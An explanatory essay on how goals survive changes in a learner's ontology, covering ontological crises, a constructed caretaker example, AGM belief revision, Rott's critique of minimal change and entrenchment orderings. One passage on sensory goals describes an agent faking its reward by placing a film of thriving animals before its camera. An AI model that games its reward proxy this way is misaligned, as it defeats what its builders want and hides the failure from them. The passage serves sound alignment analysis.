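# How value concepts should be revised when a learner's world model changes

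## What happens to a goal when the concepts it is stated in are replaced?

A value concept is a concept in which a learner states a goal or preference, such as "living thing" in the goal "protect living things". Concepts change as people learn, so a five-year-old and a biologist disagree about what is alive. When a value concept changes, the learner, whether a person or a machine, must decide what to pursue. Much of the explicit discussion comes from research on artificial agents, because a designer has to write the goal down in a definite form and so notices when that form stops working.

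A world model is a learner's representation of what exists and how it behaves, which the learner uses to predict and plan. Its ontology is the set of kinds of things, properties and states that the model distinguishes. A street map's ontology includes roads, junctions and buildings but not soil, so nobody could use the map to choose a site for a vineyard. A utility function assigns a number to each state or outcome to represent how much the learner wants it. The numbers mean little on their own, because two utility functions can give the same state very different numbers and still represent the same preferences (Abel and Ho, 2026, *The syntax and semantics of goals*).

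A utility function takes a state described in a particular ontology and returns a number, so it is undefined for states described in a different one.

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) used the term "ontological crisis" for what happens when a goal is no longer well defined because the learner has replaced the ontology in which it was stated. De Blanc's example is an agent that has been taught classical physics and must hold a region of space at a particular temperature. In the agent's physics the movement of atoms determines temperature, so a programmer can write the utility function in terms of moving atoms. Then the agent adopts quantum physics, where atoms are neither basic nor clearly defined objects. The new ontology may not include atoms at all. If *O*₀ is the set of states in the old model and *O*₁ the set in the new one, the utility function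 assigns numbers to states in *O*₀, but the agent now describes the world using states in *O*₁. It cannot plan towards its goal until it has connected the two sets.

Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* gives an everyday example. A robot collects spare change around its owner's house, using a model made up of everyday objects. A prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The robot's utility function takes a list of objects with shapes and colours as input, so it throws an error when it is given particles, and the robot crashes. The same problem can arise without a scientific revolution. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that a designer who writes a goal for a model the agent has yet to learn must guess which kinds of objects the model will contain. If nothing in the model matches the guess, the agent either fails or keeps searching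 for something that fits.

Quantum physics recovers both atoms and temperature as high-level patterns, which is presumably why most people feel that de Blanc's agent has an obvious right answer. But someone still has to specify how to recover them, and *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, notes that standard probabilistic reasoning doesn't explain very well how high-level and low-level models relate. *Natural Latents* (2025) sets out conditions under which one agent can be sure of translating its concepts into another's, and examines when scientific concepts are guaranteed to carry over into new theories.

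Keeping the ontology fixed doesn't solve the problem either. De Blanc objects that an agent with a fixed ontology is not very powerful. The essay *Ontology identification* describes another problem, using a thought experiment about an agent meant to make diamonds. If the agent can only consider hypotheses built from classical atoms, its best explanation of quantum experiments is that an enormous computer made of those atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the agent's camera.

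### New facts and new vocabulary

Most learning does not disrupt a learner's goals. Abel and Ho describe a runner who wants to avoid injury, learns that regular stretching helps, and starts to stretch. The runner's behaviour changes but the goal does not, because the goal combines with a new fact that the runner can state in words they already know. Abel and Ho regard this capacity to combine with new knowledge as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour.

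Some learning changes the concepts in which a learner's beliefs are stated. In *Science Education as Conceptual Change*, the psychologist Carey (2000) discusses preschool children who insist that cars are alive. Carey thinks these children probably lack the adult concept of life, rather than having it and being mistaken about cars. On this account, they have built a different framework, in which animals are above all things that behave, and their beliefs are true within it. Telling them that cars are not alive does not teach them that fact, because understanding it requires a concept of life that they do not yet have.

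The line between the two sorts of learning is not sharp. Carey says that many of the differences between concepts are matters of degree. The mathematician Stuart Armstrong, interviewed in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), puts everything from slightly unfamiliar surroundings to a full change of ontology on one continuum. For a goal, though, which concepts change matters more than how much they change. A modest change in the concept of injury might affect the goal of running a marathon, but a revolution in geology would not.

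### Four things that can happen to a concept

A concept can be refined, split, merged with another or dropped, and each leaves a goal in a different position.

The definition of death is an example of refinement. Before the twentieth century, as Franklin, Gorman and colleagues recount in *Concept Extrapolation* (2023), death meant that the heart had stopped. This was easy to test, and a person whose heart had stopped never responded again and their brain began to decay. Then medicine advanced until a patient's heart could stop and the patient could be up and about the next day, and doctors adopted brain death as the general definition. A police officer still using the old definition would have to arrest heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients. The concept changed in response to a change in the world, and the goal of preventing deaths survived rather well because people could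 tell which of the old features they had cared about.

Restating a goal in new concepts is not always straightforward. *Ontology identification* gives the example of redefining "person" in terms of brain regions and cognitive abilities. The new definition will either include chimpanzees or exclude them, so whoever writes it is deciding how much chimpanzees matter, perhaps without noticing.

A goal can become ambiguous when one of its concepts splits into several. Zoologists long treated giraffes as a single species. They now count four, three of which are recovering, as Rações reports in *Três das quatro espécies de girafas estão a recuperar, mas ameaças persistem* (2026). Someone who set out to save the giraffe from extinction now has to decide whether saving three of the four would be mostly a success, or whether losing the fourth would be a failure that the other three could not make up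 for. This is a mild case, because "giraffe" survives as the name of the whole group. *Conceptual Change*, an encyclopedia entry by Carol L. Smith, describes a real split as one that leaves the old concept looking incoherent and with no further use. Young children, for example, have a single notion that combines weight and density, "heavy" and "heavy for its size". If such a child is asked for the heavier of a big log and a small steel ball, the request has no definite answer until somebody chooses one of the two quantities.

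Smith reports that children's concepts of plant and animal merge. Children first see animals as beings that act and move on their own, and plants as fundamentally different, and only later see both as living things. A child who has promised to be kind to animals might then wonder whether to be kind to houseplants too. Smith distinguishes a merger from merely adding a more general word, because the properties that define the new class were not essential to either old concept. The child's original promise therefore didn't address those properties.

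Finally, a concept can disappear altogether. Chemists once explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, but the oxygen theory has no such substance. Similarly, a child who behaves well to please Father Christmas may learn that he doesn't exist. Loss of religious faith is a common example of an ontological crisis, but Dai doubts that it is a severe one, because a world of gods, people and dumb matter differs little from the same world with the number of gods set to zero. One reader replied that finding out something is unreal seems far harder than finding out it is merely not fundamental. The two are measuring different things, since deleting one item may barely change a model and still remove the whole object of someone's goal.

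These four changes also occur together. According to Carey, children merge plants and animals while splitting their old idea of "not alive" into dead, inanimate, unreal and nonexistent.

### The caretaker

The caretaker is a deliberately simple, constructed example of a learner. Its goal is to protect living things, and it takes "alive" to mean "moves by itself". Its old model has two classes. Each thing that moves by itself, such as a dog, a beetle or a robot vacuum cleaner, has a utility of 1 when the caretaker preserves it. Anything else, such as an oak, has a utility of 0.

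Then the caretaker learns some biology. It now distinguishes things that metabolise, which take in matter and energy to maintain themselves, from things that do not. Its new model has three kinds of things.

| Kind in the new model | Moves by itself | Metabolises | Utility under the old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | yes | yes | 1 |
| Plants | no | yes | 0 |
| Self-moving machines | yes | no | 1 |

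Animals count either way, but it is unclear whether machines or plants also count. Suppose a flood leaves time for only one of two rescues. The first would save four animals and three machines, and the second would save two animals and six plants. The first rescue is better if only animals count (4 to 2) or if animals and machines count (7 to 2). The second is better if animals and plants count (8 to 4) or if all three count (8 to 7).

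De Blanc's agent, which has the temperature goal, can no longer find the things its utility function refers to. The caretaker still can, because "moves by itself" makes sense in its new model. But "living" and "self-moving" used to be one concept for the caretaker and are now two, and it never had to specify which one it cared about. It has a reason to protect plants, because its goal was to protect living things and plants turn out to be alive. It also has a reason to keep protecting machines, because it has done so all along and nothing it has learned about metabolism clearly justifies stopping.

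Real children come close to this predicament. In *Preschoolers' anthropomorphizing of robots*, 93 per cent of five-year-olds answered that animals are alive and 84 per cent that ordinary artefacts are not, but their answers about two robots were no better than chance. The second half of the example is simplified, because a real caretaker's new model would not come with the boundaries of "alive" already drawn. *Using Self-Organizing Neural Network Map Combined with Ward's Clustering Algorithm*, a study of how students think about aliveness, notes that biology itself has no clear definition of the term.

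### Goals about sensations alone

A designer could avoid this problem by defining the goal over sequences of sensor inputs, without mentioning the outside world, because the inputs keep the same form even when the learner changes its mind about atoms or animals. De Blanc's example of this approach is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI weighs every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to its inputs, and acts to maximize one special input, the reward. *Ontology identification* explains why AIXI's goal can't be about objects in the outside world. AIXI treats its hypotheses as black boxes that output predictions, and there is no general rule for identifying and counting the objects within a hypothesis.

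De Blanc rejects purely sensory goals because the people who build an agent care about the changes it makes to the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may find it easier to manipulate the signal than to earn it. A caretaker that wanted its camera to show thriving animals could achieve this by placing a film of them in front of the camera. This argument concerns what builders want and does not show that an agent with purely sensory goals would be incoherent. A learner that wanted only certain sensations would be safe from ontological crises as long as it kept the same senses. De Blanc's framework assumes fixed sensors, and he lists their replacement among the problems he leaves unsolved.

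The newest version of the approach, in Wyeth and Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is more flexible. It drops the special reward input and lets a designer assign utility to whole histories of actions and inputs. But a utility function that infers the state of the world from the history needs a model of the world, and that model has an ontology, so the original problem returns. Even without that inference, the designer has to interpret hypotheses that stop making predictions after a finite number of steps. The designer can treat the missing predictions as the agent's death, which then needs a utility of its own, or as ignorance.

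### Where to look for an answer

De Blanc's remedy is to map the states of the new model back to those of the old, a method he calls ad hoc. He ends by noting that humans face ontological crises too and that someone should find out how they deal with them. Dai guesses that people keep their old ontology and values and add a few rules for using the new physics when they need it, so they never have to decide which movements of particles amount to pain. Dai bases this guess on introspection and doubts that the approach would still work in a future where minds could be copied or merged.

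Students are a better source, because researchers have watched them change their concepts for decades. The changes that Carey describes in children's ideas of animals and people take place roughly between the ages of four and twelve. These studies mostly measure concepts rather than goals, but *Environmental judgment in early childhood* (Villarroel, 2013) is an exception. Villarroel asked 118 Basque schoolchildren, most of them between four and seven, whether it is worse to harm a plant or to break a social convention, such as by picking one's nose. He separately tested whether they could tell living things from inanimate ones. The results suggested no relationship between the children's judgments and this ability. The study used only two pictures of harm to plants, so the null result is weak evidence. If it holds up, however, some children object to carving a heart into a tree before they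 classify the tree as alive, and their values depend on their concepts less than the formal problem assumes.

Observation of this kind can show how learners revise their concepts, but judging whether they do it well requires an account of good revision. The most developed account is about beliefs, and it starts from the idea that a learner should give up no more than the new information requires.

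## What does it mean to change one's beliefs as little as possible?

Philosophers call this idea the principle of minimal change, and they usually take AGM, the standard theory of belief revision, to embody it. AGM is named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, whose 1985 paper *On the logic of theory change* described how a learner can remove a sentence from its beliefs, or add one that conflicts with them, and stay consistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, the theory grew partly out of attempts by Alchourrón and Makinson to formalise changes in legal norms.

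### Belief sets and three ways to change them

AGM represents a learner's beliefs as a belief set, which is a set of sentences *K* that contains everything that follows from it. In symbols, *K* = Cn(*K*), where Cn(*X*) is the set of all logical consequences of the sentences in *X*. Nobody believes all the consequences of their beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi suggested reading *K* as what a person is committed to believing.

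The simplest change is expansion, *K* + α = Cn(*K* ∪ {α}), in which the learner adds α and removes nothing. If *K* already contains ¬α (not α), the learner ends up believing everything, because in classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence. In contraction, *K* ÷ α, the learner gives up α and enough other beliefs that α no longer follows from the rest. In revision, *K* ∗ α, the learner accepts α and gives up whatever it must to stay consistent.

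The Levi identity builds revision out of the other two operations:

*K* ∗ α = (*K* ÷ ¬α) + α

To revise by α, the learner first contracts by ¬α, giving up enough beliefs that the rest no longer imply ¬α, and then expands by adding α. Makinson and Kourousias (2006), in *Respecting relevance in belief change*, point out that only the first step is difficult. Expansion has one possible result, but there are usually several ways to stop a set of beliefs from implying ¬α.

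AGM lists postulates, which are conditions that any reasonable revision should meet, rather than picking out one correct revision. The six basic postulates follow.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | *K* ∗ α = Cn(*K* ∗ α) | The new beliefs include all their own consequences. |
| Success | α ∈ *K* ∗ α | The learner accepts the new information. |
| Inclusion | *K* ∗ α ⊆ *K* + α | Revision adds nothing that expansion would not add. |
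| Vacuity | If ¬α ∉ *K*, then *K* ∗ α = *K* + α | If α is compatible with the old beliefs, the learner keeps them all and adds α. |
| Consistency | *K* ∗ α is consistent if α is | The learner never ends up with a contradiction unless α is one. |
| Extensionality | If α and β are logically equivalent, *K* ∗ α = *K* ∗ β | The wording of the information makes no difference. |

Two supplementary postulates cover learning two things, α and β. Together they require *K* ∗ (α ∧ β) to be a subset of (*K* ∗ α) + β, and to equal it whenever β is compatible with *K* ∗ α. In that case, learning both at once gives the same result as learning α and then adding β.

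### Partial meet contraction

Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson also gave a procedure for the difficult step, which they called partial meet contraction. To contract *K* by α, the learner does the following.

1. It finds every subset of *K* that does not imply α but would do so if it contained any more of *K*. These maximal subsets are the remainders.
2. It selects the remainder or remainders that it considers best.
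3. It keeps only the sentences that all the selected remainders have in common.

A revision satisfies the six postulates in the table if and only if a learner can build it from partial meet contraction using the Levi identity.

A learner can select one remainder every time, which logicians call maxichoice contraction, or all of them, which they call full meet contraction.

### The caretaker and the oak

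Let *L* be "the oak is alive" and *M* be "the oak moves by itself". The caretaker believes *L* → *M* and ¬*M*, so it also believes ¬*L*. Then a botanist tells it that the oak is alive. By the Levi identity, the caretaker must contract by ¬*L* before adding *L*.

If the caretaker has beliefs only about these two matters, there are two remainders. Cn(¬*M*) keeps the observation that the oak does not move, and Cn(*L* ↔ *M*) keeps the theory that the oak is alive if and only if it moves. The "only if" half of that theory, *L* → *M*, is the original conditional. The other half, *M* → *L*, is included because it follows from the caretaker's belief in ¬*M*, and a maximal subset includes every belief that can be kept.

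| Remainders selected | What survives the contraction | Result after adding *L* |
|---|---|---|
| Cn(*L* ↔ *M*) | The oak is alive if and only if it moves | The oak is alive and moves by itself |
| Cn(¬*M*) | The oak does not move | The oak is alive without moving |
| Both | If the oak moves, it is alive | The oak is alive, and the caretaker suspends judgement about movement |

In the first case, the caretaker keeps its theory and concludes that the oak must move, perhaps too slowly for anyone to notice. In the second, it gives up the theory, as a biologist would want. All three results satisfy every postulate, so choosing among them requires something more, such as a ranking of how reluctant the caretaker is to give up each belief.

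The third result is a less modest compromise than it looks, because the two remainders share only *M* → *L* and its consequences. *L* already implies *M* → *L*, so the caretaker ends up with Cn(*L*), which contains only the consequences of what the botanist said.

The same thing happens when the caretaker has many other beliefs. Suppose it also believes *B*, "the beetle is alive". Because it believes ¬*L*, it also believes the weaker sentence "either the oak or the beetle is not alive". This sentence and *B* together imply ¬*L*, so no remainder contains both. Some remainder keeps the weaker sentence and drops *B*, so *B* is not common to all the remainders and the caretaker loses it. The argument works for every old belief that does not follow from *L*. The philosopher Hans Rott, in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, calls a revision like this amnesic, because the learner remembers nothing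 except the new information. Yet full meet contraction satisfies all eight AGM contraction postulates, and *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) notes that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has defended it.

### Recovery

One of those contraction postulates, recovery, is supposed to prevent needless losses:

*K* ⊆ (*K* ÷ α) + α

Under the recovery postulate, a learner that gives up α and then takes it back must regain all its original beliefs. This seems right for someone who stops believing that there is a dollar in their pocket and then finds it there after all. Recovery works because anyone who believes β also believes α → β. A contraction that satisfies recovery keeps these conditionals, so the learner can infer β again once it takes α back.

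Sometimes β should not come back. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then discovers that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had a child. Later the reader learns from a reliable source that she did have a child. Recovery then requires the reader to believe again that she had a son and a daughter, because the contraction kept the conditional "if she had a child, she had a son and a daughter". The reader's only ground for that conditional was the novel.

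In another example, someone believes that George is a mass murderer and therefore a criminal. They give up the belief that he is a criminal, so they must also give up the belief that he is a mass murderer. Then they learn that George is a shoplifter. Shoplifters are criminals, so recovery brings back the belief that he is a mass murderer.

Recovery has proved harder to drop than to criticise. Core-retainment looks like a weaker condition, since it lets a learner give up a belief only if that belief contributes in some way to implying the unwanted one. For belief sets, however, any contraction that satisfies core-retainment also satisfies recovery. Severe withdrawal, a type of contraction that Rott studied with Maurice Pagnucco, does avoid recovery, but it links unrelated beliefs. A scholar who believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest* should be able to give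 up either belief and keep the other. Under severe withdrawal, giving up at least one of them would require her to give up the other as well. In *From Doyle to AGM*, a survey of the field, Almeida and Casals (2026) report that no weaker replacement for recovery has been widely accepted.

Even if recovery were correct, it would do little to limit losses in revision. Rott observes that its effect disappears when contraction is used as a step in the Levi identity. In the oak example, the caretaker still had *M* → *L* after full meet contraction. This is equivalent to ¬*L* → ¬*M*, which would restore ¬*M* if the caretaker went back to believing ¬*L*. But the caretaker added *L* instead, so the conditional did not restore ¬*M*.

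### Belief bases

Many of these problems arise because a belief set treats a considered belief the same as its most trivial consequences. The main alternative is a belief base, a set of sentences that the learner believes in their own right. The learner revises the base and drops any derived belief that the base no longer implies. In the Cleopatra case, the base would contain "she had a son" and "she had a daughter". Each implies that she had a child, so the reader has to give up both to stop believing that she had one. Neither returns when the reader accepts that she had a child after all.

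Using a base also lets the caretaker keep its belief about the beetle, *B*. If the base is {*L* → *M*, ¬*M*, *B*}, contracting by ¬*L* gives the remainders {*L* → *M*, *B*} and {¬*M*, *B*}. Both contain *B*, so even a caretaker that keeps only what the remainders share still believes it.

Two learners can believe exactly the same things but have different bases, and they may then respond differently to the same news. Leaving the beetle aside, the bases {*L* → *M*, ¬*M*} and {¬*L*, ¬*M*} have the same consequences. But a caretaker with the second base, which had formed separate opinions about whether the oak was alive and whether it moved, would drop ¬*L* and keep ¬*M* on learning *L*. This seems to be an advantage of bases, since it ought to matter why someone believes something. It doesn't solve the original problem, however. A caretaker with the first base still has to choose between its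 theory and its observation, and as Makinson and Kourousias say of a similar example, a base does not show which of its members deserves more protection.

### Does AGM minimise change?

Rott quotes several leading figures in the field, including Gärdenfors and Makinson, saying that belief revision is about minimal change. He argues that this is a dogma, which theorists (himself included) recited without following. He objects to how people explain AGM and finds no fault with the formal theory.

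The postulates support him. Vacuity requires the learner to keep all its old beliefs only when the new information is compatible with them. When there is a conflict, the postulates require it to keep only the old beliefs that the new information implies. Freund and Lehmann (1994), in *Belief revision and rational inference*, noticed the same gap. Parikh (1999), in *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages*, showed that a learner can satisfy the basic postulates even if it throws away all its old beliefs whenever new information contradicts them. *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically* (2021) makes about the strongest claim the postulates justify, which is that some of those in an equivalent list express minimal change "of some sort".

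Rott proves that the most natural way to require a learner to change its beliefs as little as possible is useless. Suppose the learner has belief set *K* and must accept α, which contradicts *K*. Take any two different consistent belief sets that contain α, and for each one, collect the sentences lost or gained relative to *K*. Neither collection contains the other, so neither belief set is closer to *K* in this sense.

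The proof is short. If the two sets differ, one contains a sentence β that the other lacks. The set with β keeps the old belief "¬α or β", which the other loses, but it also gains the new belief "α and β", which the other does not. So whenever one set keeps an old belief that the other loses, it also adds a new belief that the other doesn't.

The caretaker's case is small enough to count. If logically equivalent sentences count as one, its old belief set has eight members.

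| Result of the revision | Old beliefs lost | New beliefs gained | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The oak is alive and moves | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| The oak is alive without moving | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| The oak is alive, and judgement suspended | 6 | 2 | 8 |

The totals are equal here because the caretaker had an opinion on everything that *L* and *M* can express. The totals can differ if the caretaker starts with other beliefs, but Rott's theorem still holds.

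An obvious response is to count only the losses, which would rule out suspending judgement but would also give the learner arbitrary opinions. A learner that minimises losses has to select a single remainder every time. Suppose the caretaker has no idea whether the pond is frozen. Since it believes ¬*L*, it believes both "the oak is not alive or the pond is frozen" and "the oak is not alive or the pond is not frozen". Together these imply ¬*L*, so one has to go, but the remainder keeps the other because it is maximal. When the caretaker adds *L*, it therefore acquires a definite opinion about the pond, and in the same way about everything else. Rott notes that AGM's founders always opposed this, and it is why their procedure lets a learner select several remainders and keep only the overlap. They knowingly accepted larger losses to avoid arbitrary opinions.

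### Replies to Rott

Minimal change is best measured by how close possible worlds are to the learner's current beliefs, rather than by how many sentences change. A possible world is a complete description of how things might be. Adam Grove showed that AGM revision, with the supplementary postulates, is equivalent to a procedure in which the learner ranks possible worlds by this closeness. When it learns α, it believes whatever holds in all of the closest worlds where α is true. Friedman and Halpern make a related proposal in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*. Their learner starts with a plausibility ranking, rules out the cases that the new information excludes, and believes what is true in the most plausible cases that remain.

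Rott answers that the ranking need not measure closeness in any ordinary sense, since the mathematics would work just as well if it ran from the farthest worlds to the nearest. The ranking can also treat all the worlds with a living oak as equally close, in which case the caretaker ends up with Cn(*L*) again. Rott's reply therefore allows a change to count as minimal even if it wipes out nearly all of a learner's old beliefs. People who agree that change should be minimal may thus agree on very little. *Belief Revision*, a critique, notes that approaches differ over what counts as a minimal change.

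Another defence is that the ranking is part of what the learner believes, so it too should change as little as possible. This rule fails over several revisions. In an example that Rott takes from Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl, a learner with no opinions hears that Fred is a bird, then that Fred is red, and finally that Fred is not a bird. The learner should still believe that Fred is red. But the smallest change to the ranking on hearing "red" promotes only the worlds in which Fred is a red bird. When the learner has to abandon those worlds, it also stops believing that Fred is red.

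Parikh's solution adds a postulate about relevance. If a learner's beliefs divide into topics with no vocabulary in common, news about one topic should not change its beliefs about the others. The caretaker then keeps its belief about the beetle, and Parikh proves that some revision procedure satisfies both this postulate and the six basic ones. Without such a postulate, AGM allows a learner not only to forget an unrelated belief but to adopt its opposite. If the caretaker selected only a remainder containing "either the oak or the beetle is not alive", then on learning that the oak is alive it would conclude that the beetle is not. In a reply written with Kourousias, Makinson, one of AGM's founders, shows how to guarantee relevance but doubts that everyone should want it. A learner might have good reason to give up a belief about one topic before a belief that connects two.

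None of this shows that it is wrong to be conservative about beliefs. Rott explicitly takes no position on that, and his argument removes only one reason for conservatism, the supposed authority of AGM. Almeida and Casals still present minimal change as one of AGM's central ideas. But they also say that AGM gives limited guidance on where a learner should get its rankings and selections, and in any real conflict these determine how many of its beliefs the learner keeps.

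### A fixed language

AGM also assumes that the learner's language stays the same. The theorist chooses one language at the start, and the old beliefs, the new information and the revised beliefs are all sentences in it. Friedman and Halpern stress that the truth of these sentences must also not change over time. A learner can therefore revise with "The block is on the table" only if the sentence includes a time.

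The result can depend on which sentences of the language are treated as basic. Parikh mentions in passing that this choice is not unique. A parent whose two children went to the cinema together might treat "both are home or neither is" as a basic sentence, and keep believing it after finding one of them at home. In the caretaker's case, if *L* and *M* are basic, its old beliefs divide into ¬*L* and ¬*M*. Under Parikh's postulate, it should then keep ¬*M* when it learns *L*, and conclude that the oak is alive but doesn't move. But *L* and *R* could be basic instead, where *R* is "the oak is alive if and only if it moves". This pair can express everything that *L* and *M* can. The old beliefs now divide into ¬*L* and *R*, so the caretaker should keep *R* and conclude that the oak moves.

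The caretaker's real position is worse, because it took "alive" to mean "moves by itself". That makes *L* → *M* true by definition, and contraction cannot remove a sentence that the learner's logic treats as a logical truth. This rules out two of the three results, so the caretaker must conclude that the oak moves. To agree with the botanist that the oak is alive and stands still, it would have to change what it means by "alive", but expansion, contraction and revision only change which sentences it believes.

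## When beliefs conflict, which should be given up first?

Suppose someone believes that all European swans are white, that the bird in a trap is a swan, that it comes from Sweden, and that Sweden is in Europe. If the bird turns out to be black, at least one of these four beliefs must be false. Peter Gärdenfors gives this example in *Belief Revision*, an introduction to the field, and points out that logic alone doesn't determine which one to give up. But hardly anyone would start by doubting that Sweden is in Europe, because people hold some beliefs more firmly than others. An entrenchment ordering ranks beliefs by how reluctantly the learner would give them up.

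Such a ranking could settle the caretaker's conflict over the oak. This works only if the caretaker holds "if the oak is alive, it moves" as an ordinary belief that it can drop, and not as part of what it means by "alive".

### Five conditions on a ranking

Gärdenfors and Makinson proposed five conditions on entrenchment in 1988. Here α ≤ β means β is at least as entrenched as α, and α < β means β is strictly more entrenched.

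| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If α ≤ β and β ≤ γ, then α ≤ γ | The comparisons fit together into a single ranking. |
| Dominance | If α implies β, then α ≤ β | A belief is never harder to give up than one of its consequences. |
| Conjunctiveness | α ≤ (α ∧ β) or β ≤ (α ∧ β) | "Both α and β" is no easier to give up than the easier of the two. |
| Minimality | If *K* is consistent, α ∉ *K* if and only if α ≤ β for every β | The bottom rank contains exactly the sentences that the learner does not believe. |
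| Maximality | If β ≤ α for every β, then α is a logical truth | Nothing except a logical truth is at the very top. |

Dominance holds because a learner can give up α without giving up its consequence β, but not the reverse. Conjunctiveness holds because giving up either α or β is enough to give up their conjunction. Together, these conditions make a conjunction exactly as entrenched as its less entrenched conjunct.

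Entrenchment is different from probability. If a hundred independent beliefs are each 99 per cent likely, the chance that they are all true is only about 37 per cent, but their conjunction is as entrenched as the least entrenched of them.

### From a ranking to a contraction

When a learner gives up α, which is not a logical truth, it keeps an old belief β on one condition:

β ∈ *K* ÷ α if and only if β ∈ *K* and α < (α ∨ β)

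Gärdenfors calls the comparison somewhat counterintuitive. It is easier to follow if "α or β" is read as "if α is false, β is still true". The learner keeps β if it is more attached to that conditional than to α.

Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that any ranking that meets the five conditions produces, by this rule, a contraction that satisfies all eight AGM postulates. They also proved that a ranking can be recovered from any contraction that satisfies these postulates. To recover it, we ask the learner to stop believing "both α and β". If the learner drops α, then β is at least as entrenched as α. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these are the same contractions that a learner gets by using a transitive ranking to choose among remainders.

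A learner that obeys all eight postulates therefore behaves as if it had an entrenchment ordering, but the theorem doesn't determine which ordering it should have.

A simpler rule keeps β whenever α < β. It produces severe withdrawal, the type of contraction that avoids recovery but links unrelated beliefs. Gärdenfors reports Rott's proof that the two rules lead to identical revisions, so the choice between them matters only when a learner gives up a belief without replacing it.

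### Two caretakers and one oak

As before, *L* is "the oak is alive" and *M* is "the oak moves by itself". The caretaker believes ¬*L* and has to give it up. ¬*L* is logically equivalent to the conjunction of two conditionals, "if the oak is alive, it moves" and "if the oak is alive, it does not move", because the oak cannot both move and not move. So ¬*L* is exactly as entrenched as the less entrenched of the two conditionals. Under the contraction rule, the caretaker also gives up that conditional and keeps the other.

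Consider two caretakers with the same beliefs but different rankings. Higher numbers mean more entrenched, and only their order matters.

| Belief about the oak | Theory-first caretaker | Observation-first caretaker |
|---|---|---|
| If it moves, it is alive | 3 | 3 |
| If it is alive, it moves | 2 | 1 |
| If it is alive, it does not move | 1 | 2 |
| It does not move | 1 | 2 |
| It is not alive | 1 | 1 |
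| **Conclusion on learning that it is alive** | It is alive and moves | It is alive and stands still |

Both caretakers obey every AGM postulate, but if they treat other plants as they treated the oak, they end up with conflicting concepts of life. The theory-first caretaker still thinks that living things are the ones that move, and it supposes that plants move unnoticed. The observation-first caretaker thinks that a thing can live without moving, so it needs a new account of what living involves. Both now protect the oak. But if they filmed a dry seed for a month and saw no movement, the theory-first caretaker would conclude that the seed was dead, while the observation-first caretaker would not know whether it was alive. Both would keep protecting the robot vacuum cleaner, because both still believe that whatever moves is alive.

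If the two conditionals rank equally, the caretaker gives up both and suspends judgement about whether the oak moves. It need not also lose its unrelated beliefs, as it did under full meet contraction. For example, it still believes that the beetle is alive, provided that "either the oak is not alive or the beetle is" ranks above ¬*L*.

Rott shows that the rule "give up whatever is least entrenched" can fail. For example, a third caretaker might easily come to think the oak is a lifeless thing that moves at night. It would be harder to persuade that the oak is alive and stands still, and hardest to persuade that the oak is alive and moves. Because of the first possibility, its belief that the oak does not move is weaker than its belief that the oak moves if it is alive. Yet when the caretaker learns that the oak is alive, it keeps the weaker belief and drops the stronger one, because the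 possibility of a lifeless, moving oak was the only reason the weaker belief was weak, and that possibility is now ruled out. The rule is reliable for two beliefs that together are exactly equivalent to the rejected one, as the two conditionals are, but not for a theory and an observation, which is how most people would describe the conflict.

### Where do rankings come from?

The usual answer is to give up the belief that explains the least. According to the encyclopedia, a learner should generally keep its beliefs in natural laws and give up beliefs in single facts, because laws explain more. This is bad advice for the caretaker, which would keep its law that "living things move", give up the single fact that "this oak stands still", and conclude that the oak moves.

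The caretaker ranks "living things metabolise" below "living things move", although a biologist would object that the first explains far more. The caretaker doesn't believe the biologist's theory yet, and minimality puts every sentence the caretaker doesn't believe at the bottom of the ranking. The ranking compares the old theory only with the learner's other old beliefs, and an old theory tends to look good against those, so the learner has to receive the better theory as new information.

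Simplicity is also hard to turn into a rank for each old belief, because it is a property of the beliefs a learner ends up with, whatever the learner believed before. Rott traces the simplicity criterion to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who thought a revised system of beliefs should fit experience, be simple and disturb the old system as little as possible. Rott complains that belief revision theorists have worked almost entirely on the last of these.

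A critique also called *Belief Revision* suggests that such orderings could simply reflect personal preferences. Doyle (1990), in *Rational Belief Revision*, makes preferences the basis of his theory. He argues that the motive for keeping as many beliefs as possible is economic rather than logical, because beliefs are useful and take effort to acquire, so discarding them is wasteful. A rational learner should therefore compare the whole belief states it could move to and choose one it prefers at least as much as any other. It might prefer a belief because it is more specific, more recent, longer established or more probable, or because it comes from a better authority.

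Doyle proves that if a learner always prefers believing more to believing less, its choices satisfy all eight contraction postulates; otherwise, its choices may violate several of them. Doyle thinks a learner can have good reason not to want more beliefs. For example, Winston Smith in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* would be better off not knowing some facts about his world, because he will be tortured if he reveals that he knows them.

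Doyle also objects to the way entrenchment handles ties. He imagines a man who must choose between two doors, one hiding a woman and the other a tiger, and who will die if he refuses to choose. Doyle argues that suspending judgement is fatal, so the man should take a stand. This doesn't quite follow, because the man can open a door without believing anything about what is behind it. Doyle himself later distinguishes assuming something in order to act from adopting it as a belief.

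### What happens at the next revision?

The caretaker will learn more than one thing, but AGM handles only the first. It takes a belief set, a ranking and a piece of news, and returns a new belief set but no new ranking. The caretaker cannot reuse the old ranking, because Minimality requires the bottom rank to contain exactly what the learner does not believe, and that has changed. After the caretaker accepts that the oak is alive, AGM would allow any ranking that fits its new beliefs, including one that reverses all its old priorities.

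Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, argue that the AGM postulates are too weak to preserve a learner's conditional beliefs, which are its views about what it would believe if it learned something else. They add four postulates for a learner that hears α and then β.

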